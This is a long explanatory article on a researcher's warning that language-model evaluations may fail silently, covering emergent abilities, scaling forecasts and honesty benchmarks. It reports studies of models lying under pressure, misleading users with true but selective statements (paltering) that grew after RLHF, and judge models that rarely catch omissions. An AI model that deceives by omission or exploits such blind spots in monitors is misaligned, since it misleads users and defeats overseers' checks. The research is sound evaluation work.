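# Lun Wang's departure from Google DeepMind and his case that the evaluation of language models is unsolved

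## What did Lun Wang say when he left Google DeepMind?

Lun Wang is a computer scientist who worked on Gemini, Google's family of large language models (LLMs), at the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. In May 2026 he announced on the social network X that he had left. He also published a short essay, dated 17 May 2026 and titled "Your Evals Will Break and You Won't See It Coming". An "eval", short for evaluation, is any procedure that measures what a model can do or how it behaves. Wang argues that today's evals will stop working, without any outward sign, if a future model differs from present ones in kind and not just in strength. He calls this the most important unsolved problem in "how we understand LLMs".

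Before he left, Wang described himself on his personal web page as a staff research scientist working on Gemini post-training, the stage of development that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. His areas were memory, tool use and audio. He earned a bachelor's degree from Peking University in 2018 and a doctorate from Berkeley in 2022 under Dawn Song, who is best known for her work on computer security. By August 2026 the Gemini app had more than 950 million monthly users, according to *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, a pair of messages to staff from Pichai, Google's chief executive, and Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder.

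Several better-known people left in the same year. Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs, startups, new data show* (2026) lists, among others, David Silver, the researcher behind the Go-playing program AlphaGo, who founded a London startup after nearly 13 years at DeepMind. It also lists Noam Shazeer, a co-lead of Gemini, who went to OpenAI in June.

Gizmodo's *Ex-Google DeepMind Researcher Warns Benchmarks Won't Save Us* quotes the post in which Wang announced his departure. He said he had been thinking a lot about evaluation before he decided to leave. "We're good at evaluating the models we have," he wrote. He thought the field was much worse at evaluating the models it is about to build, especially if they "cross into a new capability regime". By "capability regime" he meant a range of models that differ in degree but not in kind, so that the same tests stay informative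 for all of them. He added, "We will have self-evolving models, but before that, we need self-evolving evaluations."

### How developers make and test a language model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. In pretraining, the first and usually the longest stage, developers run the model over trillions of tokens. At each position, a program calculates the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that probability was 50%, the loss is about 0.69, and if it was 1%, the loss is about 4.6. The program then adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the average loss and moves on to the next batch of text.

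Developers have made models better largely by scaling, which means using more parameters, text and computing power. As these grow, the average loss tends to fall along a fairly smooth curve, so a developer can fit the curve on small models and forecast a big model's loss before training it. But the forecast is only for an average over all kinds of text. Developers still have to test the finished model to learn whether it can find a fault in a long computer program, or whether it flatters the person talking to it.

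A freshly pretrained model only continues text. Given a question, it may well produce ten more, because lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers first train it on examples of good answers and then usually apply reinforcement learning. The model writes many answers to the same request, each answer receives a score, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores may come from people who compare answers, from a program that checks a sum or runs code, or from a judge model, a language model that grades another model's output. Post-training, Wang's own field, therefore already involves measurement.

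The most familiar kind of eval is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare models. An older example is Natural Questions, which consists of questions people typed into Google's search engine, with answers taken from Wikipedia. Good benchmarks are hard to make. In *Successful language model evals*, the AI researcher Jason Wei recommends at least 1,000 examples because small tests give noisy scores. If a model gets about half the answers right, chance alone gives its score a standard error of 5 percentage points on 100 questions and about 1.6 points on 1,000. A four-point lead on the shorter test could therefore easily be due to chance.

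Two people can also run the same benchmark on the same model and get different scores. In a 2026 talk published by the conference series AI Engineer, speakers from Google DeepMind and Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science contests, described a developer that reran one of their tests on its own model and reported much better results. The developer had switched on compaction, a feature that shortens the record of a long task so that the model can keep working on it. The benchmark's organisers had left it off for every model they ran. Neither score was exactly wrong, because they measured different set-ups.

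Safety evaluations measure whether a model does things its developer doesn't want it to do, such as help with a weapon or deceive a user. A typical one gives the model a few hundred risky requests and counts how often it complies. Red-teaming is less scripted. People, and lately other models, try whatever might make the model misbehave, and developers often turn the findings into test cases for the next model. After release, many developers also run safety classifiers, which are separate models that check each output and flag any that resemble a known kind of harm.

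### The argument of the essay

Wang's case has five steps.

1. Most people who write tests assume that the next model will be a stronger version of the current one.
2. Models have changed in kind before, and the changes surprised the people testing them.
3. Nobody knows which measurable quantity would announce the next such change.
4. Training depends on evaluation, so a wrong test misleads everything that comes after it.
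5. Researchers should therefore look for order parameters, watch for meta-signals and build self-evolving evals.

People seldom write down the assumption in the first step. A benchmark author who expects the next model to be better at mathematics collects harder mathematics problems. A safety team that got last year's model to give dangerous instructions by asking indirectly will try more indirect requests on this year's model. In both cases the testers extrapolate from what they already measure. Their tests keep working if the new model differs from the old one only in degree, but if it has acquired a kind of behavior that none of the tests measure, every score may look normal. Wang gives the example of a model that steers conversations by leaving out facts but never states a false one.

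He also makes the claim about red-teaming, where it is more open to dispute because a red-teamer has no fixed list to work through and can, in principle, find anything. The likely reply is that attackers look where experience has taught them to, and that a written protocol narrows the search further. How much the protocol narrows it is an empirical question that the essay's general statement can't settle.

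Wang writes that if the next model is a different kind of thing, "our entire evaluation infrastructure breaks silently". The first step of his argument depends heavily on the word "silently", because tests often break in ways that people notice. The most common is saturation, when the leading models score so high on a benchmark that it no longer separates them, which anyone can see from the results. Wei gives a less obvious example. He used Natural Questions for a long time, but dropped it once GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, was so accurate that a mismatch between its answer and the answer key was more likely to be a mistake in the key. That failure was fairly quiet, since the test still produced normal-looking scores. But it happened because the model had become better at what the test measured, and someone could find it by reading through the mismatches. Wang has in mind a failure that may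 produce no mismatches, because nobody wrote a question about the new behaviour.

The second step explains why that possibility should be taken seriously. Researchers call an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models, present in larger ones, and could not have been predicted from the smaller models' scores. They disagree about whether such abilities really arrive suddenly or only seem to because of how testers keep score. Wang's argument depends on some version of the claim that they do arrive suddenly. If every change turned out to be gradual under a good enough measure, his first worry would be reduced to the ordinary problem of choosing better measures.

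The third step is separate, because past surprises would matter less if some measurement could now warn of new ones. Wang takes the idea of such a measurement from physics, where an order parameter is a measurable quantity that distinguishes two phases of a system and changes at the boundary between them. In an iron magnet it is the magnetisation, roughly the average direction of the atoms' magnetic moments. Above about 770 °C the moments point in every direction and average to zero, but below that temperature they line up and the average is not zero. A physicist can therefore tell which phase the iron is in by measuring one number. Someone training a language model has thousands of numbers, such as the loss, the benchmark scores and the activity of every part of the network, but no theory that identifies which one to watch for a change that has not yet happened.

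In the fourth step, the problem affects building systems as well as measuring them. Shen, Burkhardt and colleagues (2026) give an example from programming in *Who Evaluates the Evaluator*. An agent, meaning a model that acts on its own over many steps, edits its own code, runs a set of tests and keeps whichever version passes more of them, with no other criterion. Shen and colleagues observe that such systems improve for a while and then level off, and that the level depends on how good the system is and how well its builders measure "improvement".

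*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) helps explain the phrase "self-evolving models" in Wang's post. It uses "self-evolving" for methods that improve a model or an agent with data or feedback that the model or agent generates itself. Some train a model on its own solutions after a checker has removed the bad ones. In others, an agent rewrites its own code, prompts or working procedure and keeps the changes that raise its benchmark score. All of them need feedback that takes little compute to get, such as checked answers or benchmark scores. Such feedback is hard to get when the goal is to improve the development of language models itself, because measuring one proposal takes a full training run. The paper's own method therefore learns mostly from predicted gains and corrects the predictor with a small number of real runs.

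Wang has good reason to want the evaluations to come first. A person may still distrust a misleading score, from experience or from having used the model. An automatic loop that keeps whatever scores higher has no such check unless somebody builds one in, so it will carry a fault in the test into each new version. This part of the argument holds even if the second step fails, because a bad test misdirects training whether or not models ever change in kind.

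The fifth step contains three remedies. The first is to search for order parameters. The second is to watch for meta-signals, which are patterns across many test results that may show the tests are going out of date, such as a change in how scores on different tests correlate. The third is to build self-evolving evals, which use models to write new test cases as the models under test change. Finding an order parameter would be a scientific discovery, which nobody can schedule. Developers could in principle find meta-signals in results they already have, and building a self-evolving eval is an engineering task.

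### What Wang counts as unsolved

Wang says that current evals work for current models, and that the unsolved problem is evaluating models that cross into a new regime. He ranks this problem first among those in "how we understand LLMs", which leaves open how it compares with the problem of controlling such models or making them safe. His whole warning is conditional on what the next model will be.

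Wang rates current evals more highly than many people who run benchmarks do. Wei thinks well of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but finds it hard to use because its scores change with the wording of the prompt. The speakers at AI Engineer said that published results do not always reflect the actual state of things, and they complained that a very small share of the world's people write all the tests. Wang's argument does not depend on current evals being good. If scores on present models already vary with the prompt and the settings, a change in kind would be harder to spot. The disagreement does affect what to do first, because someone who thinks the existing tests are broken has a good reason to repair them before preparing for a regime that may not come.

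### How the press reported it

Inshorts' *AI researcher Lun Wang exits DeepMind, warns of benchmark gaps* (2026), a news summary of 19 May, credited Wang with noting that models often memorise tests or exploit patterns in them, but the essay does not say this. Memorising is a real problem. Researchers call it contamination when test questions or their answers turn up in a model's training data, so that the score partly measures recall. This is a fault in how present tests measure present models, and a tester can reduce it by writing new questions and keeping them secret. The problem Wang describes would remain even if every question were secret, as long as none of them tested the new behaviour.

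Gizmodo quoted Wang accurately and at some length, but ended with its own criticism that companies inflate their scores by training their models against the tests. A reader could easily mistake that for Wang's view. The article also grouped him with researchers whose farewell messages had amounted to a warning that AI will kill everyone, and summarized his worry as a failure to catch "malicious behavior" that nobody has considered yet. In his example, the model leaves out facts because its training "accidentally reinforced" the habit, not because it is malicious, so a tester who searched for hostile intent would be looking for the wrong thing.

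Gizmodo wrote that Wang had offered a solution, "kinda", and suggested that someone still employed at these companies might get started on it.

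## Do new abilities appear suddenly as models grow?

Wang's warning about future models depends on his claim that past models changed in ways nobody testing their predecessors had foreseen. The best-known evidence is research on emergent abilities, which researchers have debated since 2023.

### The jumps that researchers reported in 2022

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) is the source of the usual definition of an emergent ability, which is one that larger models have but that could not be predicted from smaller models' scores. Its lead author is the same Jason Wei who later gave up on Natural Questions. Wei and his colleagues surveyed published results for several families of models, including OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. They plotted each model's score against the number of arithmetic operations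 used to train it. For an emergent ability, the score stays near chance over a wide range of sizes and then rises well above it.

One of their examples is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. Another is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, including history and law. Models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

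The case closest to Wang's point is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it, even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suggested that the network's design or training objective might be to blame, and proposed a different design. Google's PaLM later scored above chance at 540 billion parameters without that change. The GPT-3 developers' explanation was reasonable, but they were wrong about what it would take to fix the failure.

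A later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), counts 137 abilities on Wei and colleagues' list. For six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests from many contributors, Wei and colleagues also measured the loss on the correct answers and found that it was already falling in small models whose scores were still near chance. They accepted that all-or-nothing scoring might hide gradual progress on long answers. But they thought this didn't fully explain the jumps in scores, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tests, where there is no long answer to get partly right.

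### How scoring can make steady progress look sudden

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the scoring rule. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long, and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. Under a rule called exact match, the answer scores 1 if all ten tokens are right and 0 otherwise, so the model's average score is p^10.

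| Chance of getting each token right (p) | Average number of tokens right out of ten | Share of answers entirely right (p^10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 9.0 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

When per-token accuracy rises from 0.50 to 0.80, the average answer gains three correct tokens, but the score rises only 11 points. The score then rises about 80 points as accuracy goes from 0.80 to 0.99, even though the average answer gains fewer than two more correct tokens.

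Schaeffer and colleagues tie this to model size by assuming that the loss per token follows a power law, L = (N/c)^α. Here N is the number of parameters, c is a constant, and α is a negative number, so the loss falls as N grows. Since the loss is −ln p, the chance of getting one token right is exp(−L), and the chance of getting ten right is exp(−10L). If a small model has a loss of 0.69 (p = 0.5) and the loss halves with each tenfold increase in parameters, the exact-match scores of successive models are about 0.1%, 3%, 18%, 42% and 65%. Someone who trained only the first and fourth models would report that an ability had appeared suddenly.

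Short tests make the illusion stronger, because a model that gets half the tokens right can still score zero. At p = 0.5, a model gets about one answer in 1,024 entirely right. It therefore has a 91% chance of getting none right on a test of 100 questions, and a 38% chance on a test of 1,000.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. They kept the models' answers and changed only the scoring, from exact match to the number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to correct each answer. Under the new scoring, performance improved smoothly with model size instead of jumping. When they went back to exact match but used many more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance.

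Schaeffer and colleagues also examined the emergent abilities that Wei had labelled by hand in BIG-Bench. These appeared under only 4 of the 39 scoring rules in use, and two rules accounted for more than 92% of them. One was exact match, and the other gives a point on a multiple-choice question if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option. This answers much of the objection about multiple choice, because the probability of the right option can rise steadily for a long time before it overtakes the others. For LaMDA, the jumps disappeared when they scored the probabilities directly.

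The often-quoted addition scores fit this account fairly well. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives scores of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. If one treats each answer as four independent digits, those scores imply that the models got each digit right about 32%, 53% and 95% of the time. The rise is still large, but the last step covers a thirteenfold increase in size with no model in between.

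Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some reported emergent abilities look like products of the analysis, not that language models cannot have them. Their formula assumes that errors on different tokens are independent, which they say is untrue, and they could not query PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the work had not fully dispelled the idea of emergence. A practical objection is that exact match is the right measure for many purposes, because a bank account number with nine correct digits out of ten is useless. A model's usefulness can therefore jump even if the underlying skill has grown steadily.

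### Training runs that differ only by chance

Later experiments suggest that some abilities are all-or-nothing, in a way that neither side had described. These experiments varied the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the model's starting parameters and the order of its training examples. Large training runs are so expensive that developers usually train only one model of each size, with one seed. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models to see how much the seed matters.

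In one experiment, researchers trained 200 models at each size on addition problems up to 35 digits long and tested them on 40-digit problems. At the smallest size, none of the models succeeded. At many larger sizes, the models fell into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group. As size increased, the most common score jumped, but the share of models that got more than 20% of the problems right mostly rose gradually. On a similar counting task, a chart with one model per size could show either a sudden jump or a nearly straight line, depending on the random seed.

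The split into two groups might have been another artefact of exact-match scoring, so Zhao and colleagues rescored the addition models by the largest loss on any single token of the answer. That measure changes smoothly, and the models still fell into two groups.

They then tried something closer to a real language model. Training one from scratch dozens of times would have cost too much, so they took a 0.5-billion-parameter model from the Qwen2.5 family, which the Chinese company Alibaba had released openly. They reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, then trained it again on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each proportion of questions. With 5% MMLU questions, most of the models scored near zero. With 10%, one group stayed near zero and another scored at least 25%, which is what guessing among four options would give. Above 20%,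 all 80 models scored around 25% or better. A model three times as large consistently reached that level with only 10%.

Across the 80 seeds, the loss on the MMLU answers also split into two groups, but the ordinary training loss had a single smooth peak. A developer could not have told from the average loss that some of the models could take the exam and others could not. The skill is modest, since the low-scoring group had mostly failed to learn the multiple-choice format. And resetting two layers only approximates training a model from scratch.

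A third experiment comes closer to what Wang means by a different kind of model. Zhao and colleagues trained small models to turn statements into questions, as in "My unicorn does move" and "Does my unicorn move?" The question examples fitted both the English rule, which follows the grammatical structure of the sentence, and a rule that depends only on the order of the words. On test sentences where the two rules give different answers, most of the six-layer models in one set-up scored 100% and some scored 0%. The models had learned different rules from the same mixture of data.

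On this account, a given model can either have an ability or lack it, while the chance that a model gains the ability rises gradually with size. Testers could then forecast that chance, but they would need many training runs at each size to estimate it.

### How well can anyone predict a score?

Arguments about the shape of a curve matter less if people can predict scores anyway. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 downstream tasks from an earlier study. Downstream tasks are things people want a model to do, as opposed to predicting the next token. On 18 of the 46 tasks (39%), the score followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss.

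The 39% figure measures how often a simple forecast works. Only some of the other 28 tasks showed a breakthrough. On others, larger models did worse, scores rose and then fell, or the results had too much noise or no trend. The irregularity can also come from the test. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, scores went up and down in one study and followed a clean trend in another. The studies differed in the number of answer choices, among other things. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better techniques may overcome these difficulties.

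Badly tuned small models may cause some of the trouble. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a study with the same lead author, Lourie, Cho and colleagues trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters and varied training settings such as the learning rate. When they tried only 4 settings at each size, they could find no law relating size to loss, but with 256 they could fit an accurate one. Small models were much more sensitive to their settings than large ones, so results from a careless series of small experiments can look irregular even when the underlying trend is smooth.

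The same study, a 2026 paper by Lourie and colleagues, makes the stronger assumption that models with equal perplexity have equal capabilities, even if they differ in size or architecture, so long as they had the same pretraining data. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a model with a loss of 0.69 has a perplexity of about 2. Mayilvahanan and colleagues had reported this relationship between perplexity and capabilities in 2025. As a small check, Lourie and colleagues plotted scores on several easy tasks against loss for two network designs, and all the points fell on a common trend.

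If that holds generally, it helps testers, because a large model would have no abilities that a smaller one with the same loss lacked. A change in kind would need either new data or a loss that no model had reached before. But developers often change the pretraining data for new models, and they aim for a lower loss every time. The link between abilities and loss also doesn't show which abilities a model will have at a loss no model has yet reached. Even the loss can depart from its trend, as METR, an AI evaluation group, found in OpenAI's 2026 figures.

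The Qwen experiment also seems to conflict with the idea. Those models had the same data and their training losses clustered around a single peak, but their exam results fell into two groups. Perhaps the idea holds on average but fails near the point where an ability becomes learnable.

Several groups have also improved the forecasts. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) measure how well a model predicts each token of an expert's worked solution. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still give the crucial step a high probability after reading the steps before it. They combined 80 such measurements to rank 18 reasoning models on held-out benchmarks. The rank correlation with the true order was 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement. Ranking the models by their loss on general web text gave 0.36. This doesn't contradict the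 rule about equal perplexity, because the models came from different families and had different post-training, but it shows that the rule is little help in choosing among finished models.

Patel and colleagues also fitted curves to early checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, and predicted its scores later in the same run, after about 18 times as much training. The typical error over ten benchmarks was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from the loss.

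In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to do the forecasting. It takes a model's scores over the first 20% of a training run, along with the probabilities the model gives to individual tokens, and predicts the remaining scores. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-shaped curve, even though the curve used the true future loss. The network also did well on tasks it was not trained on.

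These are good results, and they weaken any general claim that downstream scores are unpredictable. But both methods need an existing task, along with expert solutions to it for Patel and colleagues' method or early scores on it for Hu and colleagues'. Researchers therefore couldn't use either method to anticipate a behaviour that nobody has written a test for.

### Chain of thought as a change of method

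One of the largest changes in language models came mainly from a new way of using them rather than from making them larger. This was chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user gets the model to write out intermediate steps before its final answer. A model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of steps in sequence before it produces a token. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can read that result back and continue from there.

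Wei and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompting beat ordinary prompting only in models with about 100 billion parameters or more. Above that size, an already trained and tested model did better on mathematical word problems when the user changed the prompt. Its earlier scores were correct for the earlier prompt but understated what the model could do. Wang writes about the next model, but this improvement did not require a new one.

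The size at which an ability appears also depends on how a model is built and trained, and new methods can lower it. Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which PaLM beat chance with 62 billion parameters, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. They suggest that better data, including more computer code, may be part of the reason. Training on written instructions at first seemed to help only models with 68 billion parameters or more, but other researchers later got a similar effect with 11 billion and a different network design.

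From 2024, developers built chain of thought into post-training, using reinforcement learning to reward long written reasoning that ends in a correct answer. OpenAI's o3 was an early model of this type. FrontierMath is a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the starting score on it as 2% before o3 and 24% after. Extending a curve of scores against pretraining compute is unlikely to have predicted this jump. The training method explains only part of it, because o3 also used far more computing power on each answer.

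In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in about 7,000 checkpoints. For each of six benchmarks, they estimated the score that only the best 2% of models exceed at a given amount of pretraining compute. They fitted this ceiling to older models and tested it on newer ones. On four benchmarks the ceiling barely moved, and the share of newer models below it stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On hard mathematics it kept rising, so the best later models scored higher with the same pretraining compute. Models straight from pretraining were well below the ceiling in mathematics but close to it on tests of knowledge, which suggests that post-training accounts for much of the difference.

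Zhang and colleagues point out that a new type of recipe could raise a ceiling at any time. With their method, this would show up as too many new models above the line. That signal is useful, but it comes after the models exist.

This fits a weaker version of Wang's claim about new capability regimes, in which a change of kind leaves the existing tests valid but opens an area they don't cover. The old mathematics tests kept working, and everybody noticed the higher scores, so nothing broke silently. But those tests could not measure the written reasoning, which earlier models had not normally produced. Testers had to start almost from nothing on whether that text accurately describes how a model reached its answer, which is a separate question from whether the answer is right.

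### Missing a level and missing a kind

Comparing results with forecasts is another way to judge how surprising progress has been. Epoch AI did this for 2025 using the median forecasts from a survey, and most were close. On FrontierMath, the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The gap was larger on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, where the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%.

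The largest error was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. The forecast was wrong about how high the scores would be, but the benchmark already existed and still measured what people understood it to measure, so anyone could see the error once the scores came out.

Wang is worried about abilities or habits that no benchmark covers, and forecasts of benchmark scores can't reveal those, however accurate they are. But a miss like the one on Cybench shows that testers can have less time than they expect. A benchmark meant to last for years may be nearly solved before its replacement is ready.

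Forecasts about whole tasks come a little closer to predicting kinds of ability. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) covers five areas: playing games, logistics, video, game design and mathematics. For each, it lists one task that it gives AI about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and a harder one that it gives about a 20% chance. Making such a list requires thinking about what models will be able to do, not just how far a trend line will rise, but the list can include only tasks the forecaster thought of.

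### Does the dispute help Wang either way?

Wang argues that the dispute over emergence supports his case whichever side is right. If the jumps in ability are real, testers can't predict them. If all-or-nothing scoring creates the appearance of jumps, testers were still surprised, and their own tests were at fault.

The available evidence supports the first half. Zhao and colleagues found abilities that a given model either had or lacked, even under continuous measures, though the models were small or partly reset. Wang concedes more in the second half than he admits. If the scoring rule caused the surprise, a better rule chosen in advance would have given warning. Someone who counted correct digits in 2020 could have seen that GPT-3's smaller models were getting better at addition long before their exact-match scores looked impressive. The 2026 forecasting methods routinely take this kind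 of approach. If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, a good part of the problem Wang calls unsolved has an ordinary solution.

That solution covers only the tasks that somebody thought to measure, and it works best where there is a correct answer to compare with. Wang's example, a model that steers conversations by leaving out facts, has no standard answer whose tokens a program could check. But this part of his argument doesn't depend on sudden jumps. If models left out facts slightly more often with each new version, the change would be just as easy to miss if nobody tested for it.

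A change in kind also needn't be abrupt or show up as a jump in scores. Krakauer and colleagues object to how AI researchers use the word "emergence". They argue that in the rest of science it refers to a reorganisation of a system that allows a new and simpler description, such as describing a fluid by its pressure and flow instead of tracking every molecule. A model could reorganise internally while its scores rose smoothly, and a scoring rule could make a score jump when little inside the model had changed.

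Suddenness affects how much time testers have to react once they start looking. If a bad behavior develops gradually as models grow, a tester who notices a faint version in a small model can write a test for it before the large one is finished. But if training runs split into two groups, as they did for Zhao and colleagues, the small models may show no trace of the behavior, and two runs of the same large model may behave differently.

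## Can a model fail in ways its tests do not show?

Wang's main example of a silent failure is a model that steers conversations by leaving out facts. Suppose a user asks an assistant whether to put her savings into a fund. Six facts matter to the decision, three favourable and three unfavourable, and the assistant mentions only the favourable ones. Everything it tells her is true, but she ends up with the wrong idea of the fund.

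This answer would pass a test of factual accuracy. Such a test typically splits an answer into separate claims, checks each one against a reference source and reports the share that are correct, known as precision. Here, precision is three out of three. The answer's recall, the share of the relevant facts that it includes, is poor, at three out of six. But a tester can calculate recall only with a list of the facts the answer should contain, and no such list exists for most conversations.

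Low recall doesn't prove steering either, because a good short answer also leaves things out. In the fund answer, though, all the omissions favour the same side. An assistant picking three of the six facts at random would pick exactly the three good ones one time in 20, so a single conversation is weak evidence. It would do so twice in a row one time in 400. Testers could therefore detect the habit from a modest number of answers if they already suspected it and had sorted the facts into good and bad.

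### What honesty tests measure

Honesty differs from accuracy, since a model can be wrong without lying, or give the right answer in one setting and a false one in another. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues point out in *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) that many supposed tests of honesty measure only accuracy. Their benchmark separates the two. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The testers give the model a prompt that creates a reason to lie about the fact, and they also ask about it three times in neutral terms. A judge model extracts the answer from each reply, and a program compares them. The answer given under pressure counts as a lie if the neutral answers agree with each other and it contradicts them, even if the neutral answers are wrong.

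Among the ten models whose rates Ren and colleagues list, the share of examples in which the model lied ranged from 26.6% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for xAI's Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). A developer with only an accuracy test would have seen steady improvement and missed the decline in honesty, which is a fairly good example of the kind of undetected failure that worries Wang.

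The fund adviser would pass this benchmark too. Ren and colleagues deliberately designed it to test only for false statements. Their honesty score is the share of examples on which the model does not lie, so evasive replies, which they record separately, don't lower it. A model that avoided the awkward fact every time it was pressured would score 100%.

Most other tests have the same gap. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 benchmarks that bear on deception. All 50 tested for false statements, but only nine (18%) tested for omission. Three touched on true statements that mislead through emphasis, framing or implication, and none made that its main subject. Omission tests are rare partly because whoever writes one has to decide in advance what a complete answer would contain. Wang therefore describes the usual practice fairly, though the nine benchmarks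 that test for omission are exceptions.

### Tests of misleading omission

Ten months before Wang's essay, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested for something very close to his example. It measured paltering, which means using literally true statements to mislead. In one of its examples, an assistant praises a fund's past returns and leaves out its high risks. Dawn Song, Wang's doctoral supervisor, co-wrote the paper.

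Liang and colleagues wrote 2,400 scenarios for 100 kinds of assistant. In some scenarios, the assistant had information that the user lacked. A judge model labelled the replies. Paltering became more frequent and more harmful after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), post-training in which human preferences determine the scores. This fits Wang's idea of a habit that training reinforces by accident. A person who rates an encouraging answer highly may be unable to tell what it left out.

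In a related shopping experiment, the researchers told an 8-billion-parameter model that a product lacked the feature the customer wanted. The model said the product had the feature 11.8% of the time before RLHF and 67.9% of the time afterwards. An ordinary honesty test could catch these plain falsehoods. Paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements, is harder to score. When Liang and colleagues asked people to label replies, agreement between them was only 0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge model matched the majority's verdict 70% to 90% of the time, but that verdict is an unreliable standard when people disagree so much.

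*JANUS* (2026) avoids some of this trouble by giving the model a fixed set of facts. Each of its 160 items contains six facts, some favourable and some adverse, from a field such as finance or healthcare. The model writes about them twice, once from a neutral prompt and once from a prompt that gives it a goal, with the facts in the same shuffled order both times. The tester knows every fact the model could have mentioned, and can see what changes when the goal gives the model a reason to favour one side.

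This comparison has a weakness for Wang's purposes, because it will understate any general tendency to leave out bad news that a model learned in training. Such a tendency will affect the neutral version too. To see its full extent, someone would have to examine the neutral version alone and decide what a balanced account looks like.

In at least one game theory setting, nobody has to make that decision. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of advice that the economists Crawford and Sobel published in 1982. An adviser sees a number between 0 and 1 and sends a message about it to a listener, who wants to guess the number exactly. The adviser wants the guess to be too high by an amount b. The listener knows this and would not take an exact figure at face value, so in the most informative stable arrangement the adviser names only a range.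 Each range must be longer than the one below it by 4b, and the lengths must add up to 1. If b is 0.12, two ranges fit. The lower has length x and the upper x + 0.48, so x is 0.26, and a strategic adviser truthfully reveals only whether the number is above or below 0.26.

Left to themselves, the eight models in the study usually stated the true number plus b instead. When b was 0.01, 99.5% of their reports fell within 0.002 of that sum. Nearly every figure was false, but a listener who knew b could subtract it to recover the truth, so the models withheld very little. When the researchers told the models how many ranges to use, the four reasoning models gave a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages, while the others almost never did.

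This is mildly reassuring about present models, although a game about a single number is very different from a conversation about savings. It also means that a later model could start withholding information without learning anything new. A test that measured only whether models can withhold strategically would show no change.

### Why judge models miss what is absent

Developers can't pay people to read millions of conversations, so they rely on judge models. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models can notice omissions. They used notes that AI systems write from medical consultations, because a person can find what a note leaves out by comparing it with the transcript.

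Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of notes, each with a sound note and a copy containing one fault. The fault was a missing fact in 298 copies and an added or altered fact in 202. They measured how often a judge gave the faulty copy the lower score, which would happen half the time by guessing. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 79% to 94% for added or altered facts and 50% to 63% for omissions. Rewording the instructions or taking several votes changed how many notes the judge flagged but didn't make it much better at flagging the right ones.

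The judge did better when Fox and colleagues had it list the facts in the transcript and check the note for each one, instead of asking it whether anything was missing. The version that caught the most found 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the sound ones. If 30 notes in 100 had an omission, it would find about 11, miss 19 and wrongly flag about four of the other 70. It also had a transcript to compare against, which a judge of ordinary advice doesn't have.

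An earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite found that physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, so the weakness in catching omissions seems specific to machine judges. That weakness also casts some doubt on any omission test that a judge model scores.

Researchers had named and measured the behaviour in Wang's example before he wrote about it. But a developer who knew about it and tested for it could still miss most of the cases.

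### Failures that are visible in the scores

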